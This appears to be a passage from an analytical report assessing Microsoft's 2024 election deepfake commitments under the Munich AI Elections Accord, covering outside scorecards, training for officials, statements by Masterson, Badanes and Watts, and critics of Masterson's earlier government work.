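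In September Microsoft said that its campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and produced almost three million "engagements", a term it did not define. 350 million people would be about two-thirds of the combined population of the EU and Britain. The Brennan Center's score sheet (2025) records the figure as 350 million impressions, which is more plausible because an impression is a single showing of an advertisement, and one person can account for many.

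The American figures are more informative. Masterson reported more than 30 million impressions and more than 20,000 visits to official election websites, or about one visit per 1,500 impressions. Those visitors reached a reliable source on when, where and how to vote, though some might have gone there anyway. The count also does not measure whether the campaign made anyone better at recognizing a deepfake. Microsoft could have tested that by comparing the quiz scores of people who had and had not seen the campaign, but it reported no such comparison.

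### The Brennan Center's scores

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (13 February 2025) is the most systematic outside assessment. It covers three rounds of reporting: the replies to Warner, the September update, and the answers to the Center's own request in December 2024. Microsoft was one of six companies that responded in all three. Only 12 of the 27 signatories answered the Center's request.

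For each round, the researchers rated every commitment as met, partially met, or not met. They also used "not met" when a company had given no information. They took a company's best rating from the three rounds as its overall score. They accepted the companies' statements as true without checking them against outside evidence.

Overall, Microsoft scored "met" on six commitments, "partially met" on transparency and "not met" on assessing its models. It lost marks on transparency because it had published no report on removals. On model assessment, the Center found nothing about risk evaluations in any of the three replies. Microsoft may have tested its image generators for election risks without reporting it. Anthropic had described its tests and published numerical results in June 2024, so it was possible to report on such work during the campaign.

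The number of commitments met fell from six in Hutson's letter to four in the September update and two in Masterson's reply. The decline probably reflects differences between the documents more than changes in Microsoft's work. Masterson had offered "additional information and context" to an organization that already had the earlier reports, so he had no reason to repeat them.

The good scores also reflect the accord's loose wording, because the researchers compared each company's claims with the examples in the accord. Microsoft could score "met" for addressing deceptive content based on its policies, without reporting that it had removed anything. Claims accepted on trust can also be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. Microsoft said in September that it had trained more than 4,700 people, but in January it said "over three thousand", when the total should have been higher.

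### Was a quick voluntary promise worth having?

Free Press, in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), dismissed the agreement on the day of its launch as "more empty promises". The Brennan Center (2024) thought the accord could make a real difference if companies followed through, but objected that the pledges were unenforceable and had no benchmarks, so outsiders could not distinguish progress from "PR window-dressing". It asked every signatory for monthly reports on matters including staff numbers, spending, risk assessment results and the amount of content removed. Microsoft's three replies contain no staff numbers, risk assessment results or removal figures.

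The signatories argued that time was short. Smith counted more than 65 countries with elections between March and December 2024, and wrote that everyone agreed something had to be done but "too few people were doing enough". He also wanted new laws, and accepted that the industry could not protect elections alone. He said in GZERO Media's *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the 'new reality'* that the accord would help manage the problem but not fully solve it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the work "bigger than any one company" in the Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024).

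Events support Smith's view that legislation moves slowly. Microsoft endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in November 2023, and the act was still a bill ten months later, when OpenAI listed it among its own endorsements. If the companies had waited for Congress, they would have had no shared commitments during the 2024 campaign.

Urgency is a reason to act before there is a law, but it does not explain why the companies agreed on no measures of success. Counting reports and removals would not have delayed the portal. An outside audit would have been harder to arrange in time, though the signatories could have promised one for after the elections. The Brennan Center later proposed that companies pay into a common fund for such audits, with independent experts supervising the auditors.

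The outcome of the elections does not show whether the accord worked, either. The Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024. But Microsoft's analysts were already finding that foreign AI fakes had little reach in April, two months after the signing and before much of this work had begun. The simplest explanation is that the fakes were less effective than people had feared.

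### After 2024

The signatories met decision-makers in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, and the conference held a roundtable on the accord's future the following February. The commitments then expired, apparently without a successor. Companies published separate plans for the 2026 midterms. Tech Policy Press compared those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Microsoft issued its own post in September. Separate plans may suit different products, but they give outsiders even less of a common standard for judging the companies than the accord did.

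Warner again asked technology companies to act on 16 March 2026, seeking measures on transparency, collaboration and enforcement, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). Capitol Releases lists Microsoft among the 17 recipients. MeriTalk reports that Warner acknowledged Russian media manipulation had made no noticeable difference to the 2024 results but warned that generative AI had improved greatly since then. It also reports that in May a Republican and a Democrat in the House gave seven AI companies 30 days to explain how they would keep biased or inaccurate election information from voters. This request covered the chatbot answers that the Munich accord's definition had left out.

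Criticism was sharper by October. On the 20th, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* that senior Democrats who oversee intelligence and elections wanted platforms and AI companies to guard better against deceptive AI fakes, foreign influence operations and falsehoods about voting. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* that a day later, 13 days before the vote, Warner said technology companies had failed to keep their promises on deepfakes and that he had written to 25 of them. The charge is fair for Microsoft's 2024 promises on model assessment and transparency, but the company released too little information to judge its work on detection and removal.

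Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Their committees could then demand, rather than only request, the detection and removal figures that the accord had let companies withhold.

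## How Masterson and his colleagues explained the measures to officials, campaigns and the press

Masterson's 2024 public remarks on deepfakes are hard to find. His clearest public role that year was a seat on an advisory committee on AI and election security that Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, created. Hoodline's *Arizona Establishes AI and Election Security Advisory Committee to Bolster Voting Integrity* (2024) reported its first meeting in June. Fontes's *Arizona SOS Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Election Security Advisory Committee* (2025) lists Masterson among the members, along with people from OpenAI, the Brennan Center and several universities.

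The committee found that AI could streamline election work and help offices reach voters, but could also be a "super charging agent" for cyberattacks and further erode public trust. It recommended a "sandbox" where officials could try AI tools, incident response plans, and year-round voter education. Fontes wrote afterwards that the result was more about AI's potential than "doom and gloom". The committee reported as a group, so it is not known which points Masterson argued for.

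He had also spoken to journalists a year earlier, on another subject. The Online News Association's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Latest in AI Innovation* (2023) lists him as a speaker at a Microsoft breakfast during the association's conference. The organizers invited editors, reporters and sales staff who wanted to use AI to work faster or earn more.

Masterson's colleagues Ginny Badanes, who led Democracy Forward, and Clint Watts, who led the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, did more of the public explaining in 2024 than he did. Badanes and Meta's head of civil rights were scheduled to discuss the election at CDT's September event, *2024 Future of Speech Online* (2024).

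### Training for officials and campaigns

Arizona's best-known exercise took place in December 2023, before the Munich accord. Fontes gathered more than 150 election workers for two days of tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. His office had prepared the exercises with the Brennan Center and two other organizations, according to Scripps News' *Arizona's secretary of state trains election officials on threats from AI deepfakes*. CyberScoop's *Training days* (2024) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI attended.

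The session opened with a deepfake video of Fontes giving brief remarks, which the audience recognized as fake only after much prompting from the organizers. Other fakes showed a local official speaking fluent German, which he had never learned, and a member of an election non-profit throwing ballots in the garbage. A phone call used the cloned voice of an official from Fontes's office to request the passwords to voter registration databases. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center hoped participants would remember "basic things" such as secure communication channels, verified social media accounts and multifactor authentication.

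In its letter to Senator Warner, Microsoft (2024) cited a "recent" Arizona exercise as an example of its work with election officials. Teresa Hutson, who signed the letter, may have meant the December exercise, which could not have resulted from the accord, or she may have meant another one. *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2024) describes a version Fontes ran for journalists on 9 May 2024, in which they had to decide whether to spend a shrinking budget on cybersecurity or staff training. Hutson also mentioned a talk to members of the National Association of Secretaries of State, but did not say who gave it.

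According to Hutson, staff at Microsoft's own sessions for parties and campaigns explained how someone might use deceptive AI against the campaign, then what Microsoft was doing about it, and finally what the campaign could do itself. The last part covered the signing tools, the public checking site and Microsoft's Campaign Success team. The sessions were therefore partly an introduction to Microsoft's services, though the company offered these free where the law allowed. By May it had held briefings in Europe, India, South Africa, Mexico and the United States.

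| | Forecast, spring 2024 | Reported, September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | From the accord's signing to the US election | "So far this year" |
| Sessions | "Hundreds" | More than 150, in 23 countries |
| Participants | Nearly 1,000 | More than 4,700 |
| Average per session | Five at most, if "hundreds" means at least 200 | About 31 |

The September figures come from the AI Elections Accord update. Microsoft had apparently planned small briefings, perhaps for one campaign team at a time, but addressed much larger groups. It may also have counted more kinds of people. Hutson's forecast was for "political entities", while the September figure covers "political stakeholders", which could include almost anyone in politics. Even the lower total Masterson gave in January 2025, over 3,000, is three times the forecast.

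A larger audience is not necessarily better trained. A team of five can work out who will answer reporters' calls if a fake appears the night before the vote, which is harder for 31 people from different organizations. Microsoft does not appear to have reported what participants did afterwards, such as how many wrote a response plan or began signing their videos.

Election officials needed training. CyberScoop reports that CNN asked officials in all 50 states how they planned to deal with deepfakes, and fewer than half of the 33 states that replied cited a specific training session, policy or program.

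Some officials gave voters a more alarming message than Microsoft's staff did. In October 2024, Mississippi Secretary of State Michael Watson described a cybersecurity training session where he and most of the others had struggled to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. He did not say who ran the session. Watson cited a Microsoft report, the Munich accord and content credentials, and warned that one well-timed deepfake could change the outcome of a race. He advised voters to look for odd lighting, mismatched audio and awkward lip movements. Voters were unlikely to do better with these visual clues, since a room of people who knew about AI had struggled to spot the fakes.

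Microsoft was not entirely consistent on this point either. Hutson called teaching the public to "recognize warning signs" part of the first line of defense against deepfakes, but in the same answer she wrote that the company's online quiz was meant to show how hard it is to identify an AI image just by looking.

### How Badanes and Watts described the threat

Badanes told election officials to prepare without panic. Ben Hovland, chairman of the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which Masterson had once chaired, interviewed her for the agency. "It's a matter of considering the challenges but not overhyping the threats", she said, according to EAC's *Emerging Technology, AI, and Elections* (2024). Drawing on the interview, the agency advised offices to plan what they will say if someone fakes an official, test that plan in an exercise, and earn the public's trust before they need it, but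 it did not include signing content among its takeaways.

Watts went further at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in early September 2024. His team had logged hundreds of cases of Russia, Iran and China using AI over the previous 14 months. Yet The Washington Times (2024) quotes him as saying that audiences had been "remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes in crowds". He thought that people who had often watched a politician could tell when a fake was not quite right, and that social media users pointed this out to one another. But he added that people "tend to get duped" when they are alone, and that fake audio is easier to make and has more impact than fake video.

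The newspaper reports no figures for how often crowds spot deepfakes. Any such count would also omit a deepfake that fooled the whole crowd, unless Microsoft's own analysts had caught it. The Arizona audience is a counterexample, because election workers in a full ballroom did not recognize a fake of their own secretary of state, but they saw it only once and had no reason to be suspicious. A public video of a presidential candidate gets far more scrutiny, so Watts's claim may well hold for famous people but not for a county clerk whom few voters have heard speak.

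These remarks are more consistent with the warnings of 2023 than they first seem. Masterson had told the Senate that he expected foreign adversaries to use AI fakes against candidates. They did, but Microsoft's analysts saw little success. Watts said that all the Russian groups had tried deepfakes before going back to "bread-and-butter, small video manipulations".

Watts's remarks fit Microsoft's remedy, Content Credentials, less well. By Watts's account, voters are most vulnerable to audio that they hear alone, as with the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. Content Credentials could not have helped the voters who received those calls. The credentials are more useful against small manipulations of real video. Badanes later described a Russian video that added one invented line about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump to real footage of a Kamala Harris rally. A campaign that had signed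 the original could publish it for comparison, though people exposed this fake quickly anyway.

Later that month, Smith spoke more urgently in the Senate, where he called on the technology industry and the nation to "stand together" to protect elections. He was speaking about foreign interference in general, including hacking, so he did not contradict Watts. On the eve of the vote, Badanes told Politico's technology podcast to expect "chaos and confusion" through Election Day and afterwards, as quoted in Currier's *'Chaos and confusion'* (2024). She was describing foreign campaigns as a whole, so an official could accept her forecast without "overhyping" deepfakes.

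She gave her fullest account in April 2025 on *Threats, AI and Influence Operations Around Elections*, an episode of the cybersecurity podcast KBKAST. She said that, as far as Microsoft could tell, AI had not affected the outcome of any election, though people had feared an "AI apocalypse". Most Russian videos contained no AI, she said, because older methods still worked. Microsoft had expected video deepfakes but mostly saw audio ones.

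She described how Russian operators turned a fake into news. They posted a video on Telegram or X, had state media report on it, and then got friendly influencers to share it. Ordinary users passed it on, a more respectable site wrote about the online discussion, and eventually a fairly mainstream outlet might pick up the story. A reader at the end of this chain may never see the video, so judging how realistic it looks is little help to them.

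Badanes also said that detection software with 85 percent accuracy still leaves doubt about any single file, and that forgers can adjust their fakes until a known detector misses them. She added that influence operations often have no influence.

### From deepfakes to AI in the election office

By August 2025, Masterson was mainly teaching officials to use AI. At the summer conference of the National Association of Secretaries of State, he and Ethan Chumley presented a Microsoft program of workshops, demonstrations and sample code for election offices (Masterson and Chumley, 2025, *AI for Elections Accelerator*). One tool checks ballot proofs for more than a dozen common errors, such as misspelled or missing candidate names, before printing. Another finds personal data in documents so that staff can remove it before release.

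They advised against using AI to cast or count votes, or for any task where a person would find it hard to check the result or step in. They also included a color-coded comparison of the privacy of AI tools from Microsoft and its competitors. Microsoft was rating its own products in this "informal assessment", which dated from July 2024 and was a year old by then.

The lessons about deepfakes take up one slide in an annex. According to Masterson and Chumley, bad actors "didn't need shiny, high quality AI content to be effective". Amateurish images were the hardest to detect, because people expect AI pictures to look polished. Some operators used AI to copy real news sites. Others used it only for decoration, such as an illustration or a logo at the start of a video, so traces of AI in a file did not prove that its message was fake.

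The slide is the closest thing to Masterson's own assessment of deepfakes in 2024, though it is also credited to Chumley and the two men may have said more aloud. It is consistent with what Watts and Badanes had said about simple manipulations. But "effective" is vague, because a crude image can escape detection and spread widely without changing anyone's vote.

The two men also wrote that it takes "seasoned analysts" to interpret the output of video detection tools. Few county election offices employ any, so a free detector would not have been enough for them. The slides do not mention Content Credentials, which had been central to Masterson's advice to the Senate less than two years earlier.

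Microsoft's message to voters changed in a similar way. In its 2026 election announcement, the company promises new steps to support officials and campaigns, strengthen the "information ecosystem" and encourage civic participation. In 2024 it had used the slogan "Check. Recheck. Vote." to warn about deepfakes. The guidance accompanying the new announcement, *AI literacy for voters*, reuses the slogan but begins with chatbots. Microsoft advises voters to treat an AI answer as a starting point, open its links to see whether they support it, and confirm deadlines and polling places with their election office.

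Microsoft now tells voters not to "rely on appearance alone" to spot deepfakes. It advises them to ask where a video first appeared, look for the original recording, and see whether reliable news organizations report the same thing. It also advises them to check any labels and provenance information, but warns that "not all AI-generated content will be labeled". It tells voters not to share political content they cannot verify.

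This is better advice than Masterson's suggestion in 2023 that consumers could reject anything not marked as authentic. A voter who follows this advice will not take a missing label as proof that a video is real, and can hold off on sharing an unverified video without deciding that it is fake. The advice helps less during a data void, because a voter about to cast a ballot may not be able to wait for reliable reports.

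### The criticism of Masterson's government work

Masterson's sharpest critic, the Foundation for Freedom Online, objects to his earlier career more than to his work on deepfakes. In December 2024, it wrote that he had helped create the Disinformation Governance Board, a short-lived body in the Department of Homeland Security. The foundation's later article *How Microsoft Helped Build The Censorship Industry* calls him the board's "architect".

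The evidence does not support that word. In July 2021, Masterson co-wrote an article proposing a federal center on misinformation and disinformation within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), where he had worked. A month earlier, he had met a White House security official and a CISA official. The foundation concedes it does not know what they discussed. The department announced its board in April 2022, three months after Microsoft hired him, and halted it within weeks, after a public outcry.

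InfluenceWatch, whose profile of Masterson is also critical, writes only that his idea "resembled" the board. Republican senators Grassley and Hawley (2022) cited internal documents to argue that the department had planned more than the simple working group it described. Their charge about the board's purpose is serious, but it does not show that Masterson designed the board.

Criticism of the proposal itself is fairer. The foundation quotes the proposal's aim of "reducing the supply of mis- and disinformation". InfluenceWatch also quotes its second aim, reducing demand by "inoculating" the public, which is closer to the voter education that Microsoft later paid for. Still, reducing the supply of disinformation requires someone to decide what counts as disinformation, and there are good reasons not to want a federal agency to do that.

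The foundation also quotes text messages that Masterson exchanged with Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, after he had joined Microsoft. "Platforms have got to get comfortable with gov't", he wrote, adding that their hesitation was interesting. The foundation presents this as support for "government snooping". The messages it quotes are about working with platforms to counter false claims before or after they spread, and do not mention surveillance. They show that he wanted closer cooperation between government and platforms than the platforms did.

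Courts were asked to decide whether such cooperation amounted to censorship. The *Third Amended Complaint, Missouri v. Biden* (2023) lists Masterson as a defendant under his former CISA title. A complaint contains the plaintiffs' allegations, not a court's findings. Brian Fletcher, arguing for the government before the U.S. Supreme Court, said that officials may not use "coercive threats to suppress speech" but may inform, persuade and criticize. In June 2024 the Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether any official had made such threats.

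The Election Integrity Partnership was a research coalition that reported suspected election falsehoods to platforms in 2020, while Masterson was working on election security in government. The foundation also claims that the partnership arose "at the behest of the federal government", but according to the passage it quotes as proof, the partnership began with students who approached the leaders of the Stanford Internet Observatory. The coalition then formed "in consultation with CISA", which shows that the agency was involved but not that it ordered the coalition's creation.

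Masterson does not appear to have answered the foundation publicly. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media* rejects what it calls false allegations about the work of the observatory, where Masterson was later a fellow. According to a written reply in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), Twitter's staff checked reports against the company's own rules and took no action when they found no violation. Twitter could therefore decline to act on a report, though it may still have felt pressure.

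The foundation also criticizes Masterson's Senate statement, in which he described Microsoft's ban on using its AI services to create or share "fraudulent, false, or misleading" information but did not say who would judge what is true. The objection is reasonable because company staff must interpret the rule, even though it governs only Microsoft's own services. It applies less to Content Credentials, which leave that judgment to viewers.
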